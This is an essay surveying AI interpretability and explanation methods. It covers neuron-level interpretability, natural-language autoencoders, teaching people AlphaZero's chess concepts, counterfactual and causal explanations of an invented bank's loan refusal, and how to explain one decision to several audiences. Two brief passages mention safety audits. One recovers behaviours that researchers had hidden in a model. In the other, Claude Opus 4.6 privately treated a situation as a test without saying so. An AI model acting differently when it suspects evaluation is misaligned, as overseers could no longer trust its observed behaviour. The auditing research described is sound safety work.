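TCAV tests ideas that someone has thought of in advance. Many researchers would like to start from the model's own parts and find out what each one does. The obvious parts are neurons, single units that each output one number. For several years, however, most of the field thought that studying individual neurons was the wrong way to understand language models. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to apparently unrelated things. Researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to break the activity of many neurons into cleaner "features", and studied those.

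In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped popularise the earlier view. One famous neuron in Inception V1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape they share. If so, the neuron was understandable all along, but the people looking at it lacked the right concept.

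Cammarata gives a similar explanation for many neurons in language models. As a neuron develops in training, he says, it starts to detect related things too. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "neuron pole". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of these poles have one main function and another 7% or so have two related functions. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

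Earlier figures were very different. Cammarata recalls that in 2023, Anthropic's rater gave the median neuron of a small language model 0 out of 14 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

Better models and tools may explain much of the change, but so may the standard for what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata counts these as related, and he acknowledges that the percentage depends on such choices, including how weak a response has to be before researchers ignore it. An automated tool that looked only at the preceding words had judged some of the neuron's jobs unrelated, but closer inspection showed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat"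 was about to come next.

Whether two things are related also depends on what the person judging knows. The girl might see no connection between a ship and a steam engine. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, gives an example that would puzzle many adults. One neuron is active for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John". An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. To see the connection, a reader has to look at what the neuron adds to the output, and it helps to have heard of the tool.

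By that measure, Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute one concept now and an unrelated one later, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested written descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote the descriptions, and another AI model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when distinguishing passages that activated the neuron from random text. The descriptions could also be used to write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, the words and parts of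 words that language models process.

These tests are much better than asking whether a description sounds sensible, because a wrong description would fail them. But random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds to Colorado, a judge can do well just by noticing which passage mentions American places, so a passage about Utah would be a harder test. Tigges and colleagues also tested how well descriptions could stand in for a neuron's behaviour. When they switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage, counting only situations where the neuron was strongly active.

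The judge in these tests was a language model, which has read far more than any person and doesn't get tired. Its success shows that the descriptions contain the right information, but people might not be able to extract it. In the circuit study by Ai and colleagues, language models gave high marks to explanations that didn't help people learn. Researchers could test whether people can use the descriptions by giving them the same ones and asking them to choose between two passages, as Borowski's participants chose between two photographs.

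If an automatic score agrees closely with people's judgments, it can reasonably replace most of the human judging. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) checked such a score against human responses, some from a new experiment, and then applied it to more than 70 million units in image models. Units in more accurate models tended to be less interpretable. Cammarata, by contrast, reports that improvements to the design of Inception V1 made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. The two results may both be right, because Cammarata retrained one family of networks and concentrated on features he could trace in detail, while Zimmermann's team compared hundreds of models by how well people could match pictures.

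### Too many neurons to read

Even if every neuron had a short, accurate description, there would be a great many descriptions. But Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already reported that researchers needed no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features to account for what a model does.

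The neurons that remain may still be too many for a person to follow. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token, and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest model is so much bigger that it needed about twenty times as many neurons in total. So as these models grow, a smaller share of their neurons matters at each step, but a person trying to follow the step has more to read. The radiologist who can't use a full list of a network's weights has the same trouble with a shorter list of labelled neurons.

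Other researchers were also sceptical of Cammarata's conclusions. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Someone could know what 90% of the words in a language mean and still understand very little of a book of legal argument written in it.

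AI systems already do much of the reading. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the relevant neurons from their descriptions and from examples of what activated them. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. A safety team can use such results without reading thousands of descriptions, but it then depends on the agent's selection.

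Another approach translates a model's whole internal state into sentences instead of examining its individual parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. One turns a list of activations into a description, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output. The researchers corroborated these findings with other methods.

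Almost anyone can read such a description, which is a big advantage over a grid of coloured pixels. But training rewards a description for how well the second model can reconstruct the original activations from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being interpretable or faithful to the model, although the descriptions did become more informative in their tests. A newcomer may mistake the fluent sentences for the model's own report of its thoughts, but a separate model writes them.

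### Learning the model's concepts

With all these methods, researchers try to fit what a model does into ideas that people already have. When no existing idea fits, they can settle for the nearest one or try to teach people a new one. "Cat or car" was a poor description of the neuron in Inception V1. "V shape" is better, but it was only luck that people already had a concept of a V. The father faced the same choice when he told his daughter that her brother's body could stop the germs because her brother had been ill before. She may never have thought of a body changing in that way, and restating "30 in 100" in another form would not have given her the idea.

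The best-known attempt to teach people a machine's concepts used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the line of play it chose from weaker alternatives. They kept a concept only if another AI system played more like AlphaZero after training on examples of it, and if the concept was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of games between people.

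Four top grandmasters then tried chess puzzles that illustrated some of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or definitions for the concepts. All four solved a larger share of the new puzzles than of the first set, with gains of about 6 to 42 percentage points.

This is a stronger test than a rating, because the grandmasters had to choose moves in positions they hadn't seen before. But there were only four grandmasters, and each solved few puzzles, so the smallest gain could easily be due to chance. It would also help to compare them with grandmasters who had practised on ordinary puzzles of the same difficulty, since players might improve just by getting used to looking for unusual moves.

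The audience was also about as expert as a chess audience can be. A grandmaster who sees AlphaZero's move already knows which moves a strong player would normally consider and why, so she can concentrate on how this one differs. A beginner would probably find the normal move and AlphaZero's move equally puzzling. The study shows that people can learn some concepts from a machine when they already know nearly all the related ones. It is much weaker evidence that a patient or the girl could learn what a medical model has found.

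Kola Ayonrinde argued in 2025 that interpretability is a problem of two-way communication. People need to communicate their concepts to machines, and they may also have to learn some of the machines' concepts instead of expecting a translation into familiar terms. In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose inventing new words for this purpose. They taught a language model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made its answers more varied. Both words communicated a human idea to a machine. Teaching a person a machine's concept is harder, because researchers can train a model on thousands of examples, while a person has to want to learn the word and find time to practise.

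If the throat model relied on a fine texture that doctors had no name for, the clinic could teach its specialists to see it, much as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's solutions. It could show them pairs of photographs, let them guess the model's label and then tell them the answer. After enough practice, the specialists might see the texture for themselves and could check whether it is associated with infection. The girl's father has only one photograph and a few minutes, so a specialist would have to tell him, in words he already knows, that the surface of his daughter's tonsils looks the way it often does in children with this infection.

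## Causal and counterfactual explanations

The girl could do little with a rate, but she could use the causal explanation that her brother had already had the illness. If this held generally, anyone who got nothing from a statistic would do better with a causal explanation. Loan decisions are a good test, because most applicants know nothing about the model that assessed them.

Take an invented bank whose model approves an application when

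2 × income − 3 × missed payments ≥ 5,

with income in units of £10,000 a year. One applicant earns £40,000 and has missed two payments. She scores 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 2, so the model refuses her.

### Three explanations of one refusal

The bank could give her any of these explanations, and all of them are true:

- **A statistic.** Applicants with her score default more often than applicants who score 5 or more.
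- **A feature attribution**, which divides a model's output into amounts credited to each input. The bank's average applicant earns £50,000, has missed one payment and scores 7. She scores 5 points less, 2 because of her income and 3 because of her missed payments.
- **A counterfactual explanation**, which states what would have had to differ for the outcome to differ. She would have got the loan with an income of £55,000, or with one missed payment fewer.

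The statistic is useful to the bank's risk manager, who has to decide whether 5 is a sensible threshold. It explains why the bank turns away people with her score, but not how she got that score. It also describes a group, some of whom would have repaid.

The attribution multiplies each input's weight by its distance from the average, so income contributes 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 and missed payments contribute −3 × (2 − 1) = −3. An analyst can use such figures to check what drives the model's scores across thousands of applications. The applicant could easily misread them, because they leave out the threshold. Raising her income to the average would remove the −2, but her score would be 4 and the model would still refuse her.

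The figures also depend on the comparison. Another applicant earns £70,000, has missed three payments and just qualifies with a score of 5. Compared with him, she gets −6 for income and +3 for missed payments, so her two missed payments now count in her favour. Both attributions are correct, but each involves a contrast, as the girl's question does, and a reader who doesn't know what the contrast is can't interpret the numbers.

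For a simple weighted sum, the popular attribution method SHAP normally gives these same figures. Most models are more complicated. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) warn in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that attributions can be uninformative about complex models, and that readers can't tell from the figures when this has happened.

The counterfactual suits the applicant best, since it gives her a target and requires no arithmetic. But it leaves out most of the rule. She can't tell from it that she would need an income of £70,000 if she missed a third payment.

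### Explaining a decision without opening the model

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions while lawyers were debating whether European law gave people a right to an explanation. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if her income had been £45,000. She learns this without learning how the model works internally.

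They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and help them get a different result in future. By their definition, a counterfactual explanation changes some variables, ideally as little as possible, while "all other variables" stay the same.

What counts as a small change depends on how we measure it. Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a model that scored law students by their grade average, entrance exam result and race. They asked what would have given each student an average score. With the raw numbers, the method tended to produce large changes in grades, because grades cover a much narrower range than exam results. One student would have needed a grade average of 8.4 instead of 2.7. When the measure was adjusted for the different ranges, he could have kept the same grades but would have needed an exam result of 34.9 instead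 of 18.3.

For both black students in the sample, the counterfactual changed their race to white as well as their exam result. A student can't act on that to change the next decision, but a lawyer could use it to contest this one by arguing that the score depends on race.

The loan applicant has a milder version of the same problem, because she can't go back and make a payment she missed. But if she made the payment and the bank recorded it as missed, she now knows that correcting the record would be enough. Wachter and colleagues had this kind of checking in mind when they decided not to model how the variables affect each other. They also thought an accurate causal model would be very difficult to build and to explain to a lay audience.

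### Causes in the model and causes in the world

"Missed payments lower the applicant's credit score" is a causal claim about the scoring model. Anyone with access to the model can check it by changing the number of missed payments and running the model again. This test doesn't show whether missing payments makes people more likely to default. Losing a job might cause both, just as a drop in air pressure can cause both a falling barometer reading and a storm.

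Wachter and colleagues illustrate the difference with a man who trusts Capricorns more than other people. "If you had been a Capricorn, he would have trusted you" may truly explain his opinion, even though birthdays have nothing to do with honesty.

In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) note that most explanations of models are not causal explanations of the world, and recommend telling users so. Someone who makes the suggested change may well get a different output, but shouldn't conclude anything more. If our applicant worked overtime for a few months, her income might rise enough for the model to approve her even though she was no better able to repay the loan over ten years. That matters a good deal to the bank, and to her if she takes the loan.

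### When the advice fails

Suppose the applicant takes the bank's advice and finds a job in another city that pays £55,000. Her rent goes up too, and she misses a third payment. Her new score is 2 × 5.5 − 3 × 3 = 2, the same as before. The bank told her the truth, since £55,000 would have been enough with two missed payments, but she couldn't change her income and keep everything else the same.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) analyse this problem in *Algorithmic Recourse*. Recourse here means the actions a person can take to reverse an unfavourable decision. In one example, a team wants a better rice harvest and learns that a field at a higher altitude would improve the predicted yield. But moving the field up 100 metres also lowers the temperature by about 1°C, so the prediction may not improve.

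Advice can also demand too much. In another example, a model grants a loan if

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000.

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, which is below the required 225,000. According to a counterfactual that changes only her salary, she needs a raise of $25,000, to $100,000. But if people in her position save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to her balance, and that is enough, since 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

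Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if the features a person changes don't affect her other features. Otherwise, she has to hold those other features fixed, which may be difficult or impossible. They propose searching for the successful action that takes the least effort, after accounting for its effects on other features. This requires causal knowledge, which Wachter and colleagues had hoped to do without. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), later work proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, though knowing only which features affect which can make success likely.

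Even when the features don't affect each other, people may read more into a counterfactual than it contains. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old who learns that she needs $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000, and plans to save $5,000 a year. She assumes that more than $14,000 would also be fine, and that being 34 by then won't matter. Both assumptions are false for some models, and she has no way of knowing this.

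Their remedy is an "explanation card" that adds the conditions under which the advice holds. On one card, for a model trained on German credit data, the advice to an applicant is to save 100 Deutschmarks. Any larger amount also works as long as she doesn't open a checking account, but a change of job or in the number of her dependants could alter the result. For our applicant, one extra clause would have been enough to warn her about the rent: an income of £55,000 or more, provided that she misses no more payments.

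### What people learn, and what they like

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) compared causes and counterfactuals directly in *Features of Explainability*. They told 127 people about an app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Participants judged 40 cases and got feedback after each one. For one group, the feedback included a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group read a cause, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A third group read only that he was over the limit. All three groups then judged 40 new cases without help.

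| Feedback | Correct, both phases | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Cause | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was reliably more accurate than the group that read only the outcome, but its advantage over the group that read causes was about two percentage points and could be chance. Counterfactuals received clearly higher ratings than causes for satisfaction and trust, so judging by the ratings alone would exaggerate their advantage in accuracy.

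People were no more satisfied with a cause than with no explanation. One likely reason, which Warren and colleagues also suggest, is that "because he drank 4 units" gave participants no new information. The number was already on the screen, whereas the counterfactual added that 3 units would have been acceptable. The causal explanations also lacked a mechanism, and including one had improved adults' ratings of explanations in Vasil and Lombrozo's experiments. So the result is evidence against bare "because" sentences, not against causal explanation in general.

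Later findings are mixed. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided on loan applications with help from an AI model. Feature attributions didn't significantly improve their decisions. Counterfactuals also missed the study's strict significance threshold in the main test, but an exploratory analysis linked them to higher accuracy, with less benefit when the AI was right. Yet people found the counterfactuals less understandable, which is nearly the opposite of Warren's pattern. This may be because each participant in that condition saw three alternative applications rather than one short sentence.

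Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI model's help. Some saw no explanation, some saw how important each feature was, and others saw a counterfactual with either single values or ranges. Only the people who saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than those with no explanation. They also chose to rely on the AI more often, though not when the researchers hid some of the facts about the house.

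This fits the worry about the 32-year-old saver, because a range gives people some of the information they would have to guess from a single value. The ranges were better than no explanation, but not significantly better than the other explanations. None of the explanations helped people predict what the AI would say about a new house, so people may have made better use of its advice without learning how it worked.

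A language model's explanations of its own answers can make people much more confident in predicting its behavior but only slightly more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4, now an old model, would answer follow-up questions. After they read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

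*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes an experiment by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals improved people's understanding but did not reliably raise their confidence.

The kind of explanation people prefer also depends on what they are trying to do. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) asked 17 people about explanations for smart homes, where a lamp may come on unexpectedly because of a rule somebody set. Participants liked the simpler wording of causal explanations and preferred them when short of time, but preferred counterfactual explanations when they wanted to fix the problem. The study is very small, but the result is plausible.

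People also seem to want a reason along with the comparison. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tested "even if" explanations of loan decisions, which describe a change that would have made no difference. For example, our applicant's bank could tell her that it would have refused her even with an income of £50,000. Participants usually preferred a version that also named a second feature to help explain why, such as our applicant's missed payments. They preferred it by 80% to 20% for refusals and 69% to 31% for approvals. The study measured which version people found more useful, not what they learned from it.

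### Changing a network from the inside

All the explanations above compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Researchers who have the model itself can also intervene in the middle of its calculation:

1. Run the model on an input and record its activations, the values it calculates along the way.
2. Replace one activation with zero, or with its value from a different input.
3. Let the rest of the calculation run as usual.
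4. Compare the new output with the old one.

Suppose the loan model stores 2 × income as *a* and 3 × missed payments as *b*, then subtracts *b* from *a*. For our applicant, *a* is 8, *b* is 6 and the output is 2. If we replace *b* with 3, its value for someone who has missed one payment, the output becomes 5 and the model approves our applicant. If we replace it with 0, the output becomes 8. Either experiment shows that the model uses *b*, but the size of the effect depends on the replacement, just as the attributions depended on the comparison.

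Nobody knows beforehand what each activation in a large language model stands for or which ones to change. In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which uses attribution graphs to study its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. These graphs show which features were active for a particular prompt and how they influenced each other and the output.

For example, if a model correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, such a graph might suggest that "Dallas" activated a feature for Texas, which then led to "Austin". Researchers can test this by replacing the Texas feature with one for California. If the model now answers "Sacramento", this is good evidence that it identified the state first and did not just associate Dallas with Austin.

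Anthropic's researchers say that the graphs only partially trace the steps from a prompt to a response. The graphs provide hypotheses, which the researchers then test by changing activations. Some of the findings are easy to state. In his blog entry *27th March 2025*, Willison (2025) picked out the finding that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

The graphs are much harder to use than that sentence. A reader needs to know that researchers chose the features' labels, that each graph covers only one prompt, and which arrows somebody has tested. A newcomer would probably mistake a graph for a complete flow chart of the model's reasoning. Interventions provide some of the strongest evidence about what causes a model's output, but few people can interpret the results without help.

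### Fitting the model and fitting the reader

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations of a neural network that refer to real things inside it, follow the causes step by step without gaps, and could turn out to be wrong. They contrast these explanations with statistical ones like Salmon's.

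They argue that we can define exactly what it means for such an explanation to fit. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful, a stricter standard, to the extent that its intermediate values also match the model's activations at each layer over a specified range of inputs.

The loan model shows the difference. Suppose an analyst thinks that it subtracts missed payments from income, doubles the result, and then subtracts missed payments again. For every possible applicant, this gives the right score, because

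2 × (income − missed payments) − missed payments = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments.

In our applicant's case, however, the analyst expects the model to contain the values 4 and 2, when it contains 8 and 6. His explanation is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful. This doesn't matter to the applicant, because the analyst would still correctly tell her that she needed £55,000, but it matters a lot to an engineer who wants to edit the model, because she would be looking for values that aren't there.

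This definition doesn't mention a reader, so whether an explanation fits can't depend on who finds it clear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people must choose how to measure the fit and how close it has to be, and that these choices depend on their purposes. Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system will want a more precise explanation than someone who wants to make a crude adjustment. Once people have chosen a measure, though, how well an explanation fits is a matter of fact.

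A complete copy of the network would match every activation, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want explanations to be compressed and understandable as well as accurate. They call the best explanation "interpreter-relative" because it depends on the concepts people already have and what they want to do. They suggest more research on what makes explanations accessible, especially to a diverse range of people.

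There may not always be an explanation that is both faithful and understandable. A network might rely on "alien concepts", which no human could grasp however good the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability can succeed only if such concepts are rare or unimportant. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the hope that people can understand all, or at least most, of what is important about a network's behaviour. They present it as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true.

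Even if it is true, "people" here means those with enough time, good explanations, and tools to help them think and remember. A researcher may have all of these, but the loan applicant has a letter from the bank, and someone still has to work out which few facts about the model to include in it.

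## Explaining one decision to several audiences

People other than the applicant may also ask why the bank refused her loan. A clerk has to tell her about the refusal, a manager set the threshold, an engineer maintains the model, and a regulator may want to know whether the bank treats its customers fairly. The bank could give them all the same explanation, write a separate one for each, or keep a single record that answers several questions. It also has to choose what to tell each person, which could depend on their role, what they know or what they ask.

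### Roles and goals

In *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), Tomsett, Braines and colleagues distinguish six roles people can have in relation to an AI system, and use a loan application as one of their examples.

| Role | What the person does | In a loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Builds or owns the system | The lender, or a firm that built the model for it |
| Operator | Gives the system inputs and receives its outputs | Staff who deal with customers |
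| Executor | Makes decisions using the outputs | Senior staff who set the rules for lending |
| Decision-subject | Lives with the decision | The applicant |
| Data-subject | Supplied data that trained the model, perhaps unknowingly | Earlier applicants |
| Examiner | Audits or investigates the system | A regulator or ombudsman |

People in these roles want different things from an explanation. Creators want to improve the system, while decision-subjects may want to challenge the decision or get a better one next time. An earlier customer might want to know what would happen if the bank deleted her data. If the system is a neural network, the deletion wouldn't affect its decisions until someone retrained it.

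These aims can conflict. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a lender may not want an applicant to understand the model too well, in case she games it. This worry is reasonable for anything she can change without becoming better able to repay, such as a few months of overtime, but not for a missed payment already on her record.

One person can also have several roles. A driver who uses a route-planning app operates it, decides whether to follow its advice and lives with the result. In medicine, Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the executor is the doctor or the patient, and noted that a parent may decide for a child. So at the clinic that photographed the girl's throat, her father might be the executor and she would be the decision-subject. The clinic can infer from these roles that he needs to choose a treatment, but not that she wants to know why her brother is well.

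Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, sort people by their goals instead:

- **Affectees** can't build or use the system but have to live with its outputs. They need to know how a different input would have changed the output.
- **Users** want to achieve something with the system. They need to know what it is for and when it works well.
- **Engineers** want to build or change the system. They need to know the causal process inside it.

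The analyst's wrong guess about the steps inside the loan model wouldn't harm a person affected by its decision, because that person doesn't need to know how the model calculates its answer.

Zhou and Danks think that understanding a system matters only because it helps people reach their goals. Someone who can reach all her goals with a system she doesn't understand has no obvious reason to demand a different one. This seems right for a driver whose navigation app always gets her home, but it is less convincing for someone who can't reverse a decision and still wants the real reason for it. They could reply that knowing the reason is itself a goal, and they accept that their list of groups may be incomplete.

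Affectees may also need information assigned to other categories. Suppose the applicant missed her payments because she was in hospital. To argue that those missed payments shouldn't count against her, she has to know what the score is supposed to predict, which is information Zhou and Danks assign to users.

### Role, knowledge or question?

Suppose the applicant is a software engineer. The bank would send her a counterfactual explanation if it went by her role as an applicant, and might send her the formula if it went by her knowledge. But if she asks what she should change, she needs to hear about the £55,000 income like anyone else, and the formula would leave her to work that out herself. If she asks how the bank calculated her score, the counterfactual doesn't answer her question. Zhou and Danks would count her as an engineer while she has that goal, whatever her relationship to the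 bank.

So her question should decide which facts she gets, since even questions on the same subject can need different facts. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks why most successful applicants are male, which is a question about the world. "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about one decision, and a question about the model's weights is about the model. An answer to one of these questions is not a simplified answer to another.

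The bank should choose how much to explain based on what she already knows. If she is a software engineer, she may not need an explanation of what a threshold is, but the bank still has to tell her that the threshold is 5.

A person's role is useful mainly when the bank can't ask her what she wants to know, because it is a fair guide to what people in that role usually ask. Her role also affects what she may see. A regulator may be entitled to look at other customers' files, but the applicant isn't, even if she would understand them well.

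Confidential formulas are a harder case. Zhou and Danks observe that companies are often reluctant to reveal how a system works, and that only engineers need to know. A bank could exploit this by treating every customer as an affectee, so that nobody outside the bank counted as needing the formula. It would be better to let customers choose their own questions and make the bank give a reason for each one it won't answer.

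### One explanation for everyone

The simplest policy is to send everyone the same text. This is cheap, and the bank doesn't have to guess who is reading. The bank also can't tell the applicant one thing and the regulator another, and anyone who doubts the explanation can ask someone better informed to read the same text.

People can read the same page and come away with different needs unmet. *Explanation for Whom?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, begins with a developer and a regulator who carefully read the same chart of feature attributions and still disagree about whether it explains anything. A more accurate chart wouldn't settle their disagreement if the regulator wants to know whether the rule is fair.

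If the bank wrote one explanation for everyone, it might have to include the training data for an engineer and the default rates for a regulator, and the applicant would have to search through all of it for the two sentences useful to her. When the school nurse didn't know who would read her answer about the brother, adding one clause was usually worth it, but the bank's readers need information that is too different for one more clause to cover.

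A single explanation therefore works best when readers have similar questions, or when the whole rule is short. The invented bank's rule has only two inputs and might fit in everyone's letter, but few real models are that simple.

### A separate explanation for each audience

Writing a separate explanation for each audience keeps each one short and answers each reader's question in words she knows. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) recommends working out who needs an explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it, but notes the risk that some people will end up knowing more than others.

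Separate explanations can also seem to contradict each other. Our applicant's two missed payments count against her compared with the average applicant, but in her favour compared with the customer who had missed three. If the bank used the first comparison in her letter and the second in its report to the regulator, both figures would be correct, but her payment record would appear to have hurt her in the letter and helped her in the report. Stating the comparison in each document removes the apparent contradiction, but someone trying to simplify the letter may well cut that detail.

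A more serious danger is that the bank will choose explanations to suit itself. Suppose it wrongly recorded one of the applicant's payments as missed. If the bank tells her that she would have been approved with one fewer missed payment, she may complain. If it mentions only the £55,000 income, she will probably look for a better job. Both explanations are true, and she can't tell from the one she receives that the bank could have given another.

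Zhou and Danks would even allow a strictly false simplification, arguing that it can help someone reach her goals as long as it is wrong only about conditions she never meets. For example, "You would get the loan with an income of £55,000" does no harm to an applicant who keeps up her payments, but it would badly mislead the one who moved to a more expensive city and missed a third.

The bank can't know which of these applicants it is writing to, so it should include the condition. Zhou and Danks agree that truth is the right default, but they think the final test is whether the reader succeeds. That test is of limited use to whoever writes the letter, because they can't yet know whether the reader will succeed.

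### One record with several answers

*Explanation for Whom?* proposes a third policy, which it calls hospitality. A hospitable record gives a separate, labelled answer to each of several legitimate questions about a case. All of the answers come from the same decision, and where they diverge, the record shows this openly instead of blending them into one verdict. For the refused loan, it might look like this:

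| Question | Answer | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| What would have got her the loan? | An income of £55,000, or one missed payment fewer | Only if nothing else had changed |
| How did the model calculate her score? | 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 2, and she needed 5 | Describes the model, not her character |
| Did her missed payments count against her? | Yes compared with the average applicant, no compared with someone who missed three | Depends on the comparison |
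| Why is the threshold 5? | Applicants who score less default more often | Some of them would have repaid |
| Would a higher income make her likelier to repay? | The bank doesn't know | The model would approve her anyway |

The first and last answers differ because a higher income would have changed the decision, but nobody knows whether it would have changed the risk. "Your income was too low" hides this difference because it sounds like a statement about both.

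This policy has most of the advantages of the other two. The applicant can read one row and ignore the rest, then return to another if her question changes. The bank would find it harder to steer her away from her payment record, because both ways of getting the loan are in the same row.

It also has drawbacks. Someone must decide which questions are legitimate, and a bank could leave out the awkward ones. A reader who wanted a plain answer may find "yes and no" unhelpful. If part of the record is confidential, the applicant still has to trust somebody who can see all of it.

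A record can also look complete but be empty or false. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) argues that a good record of a decision lets a reader explain the decision, see the limits of what it establishes, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes made 164 versions of three invented records, giving each version a single defect. A standard automatic format check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose rule, limits and route of challenge were blank. Brandes added stricter checks, but a false record can pass those too.

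People don't always fill in such records properly. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms have to give reasons when they restrict someone's content or account. Brandes looked at 25 statements from 25 platforms, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded it before Brandes checked the results, but it shows that a platform can easily complete the form without explaining why the rule applies.

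For a decision like the refused loan, it is probably best to combine the second and third policies. The bank would keep one full record, send each person a short letter based on it, and tell them how to see the rest. A regulator could then compare the letters with the record to check whether the bank had been selective.

### An exact number and what it means

Whoever writes those letters has to decide what to do with the numbers. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Broniatowski distinguishes a number's exact value from its "gist", what it means for a decision. A weather model might give a 6.1342% chance of rain. Most people heading for the beach take that to mean "essentially no chance" and go. A meteorologist who looks at how the model produced that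 figure might recognise an approaching cold front and stay at home.

Working out the gist takes background knowledge. Broniatowski imagines several programs that sort online accounts into malicious and harmless ones. One is right 52.4% of the time and another 26.7%. A beginner would prefer the first, but an expert knows that 52.4% is little better than tossing a coin, and that reversing every answer from the second program would give the right answer 73.3% of the time.

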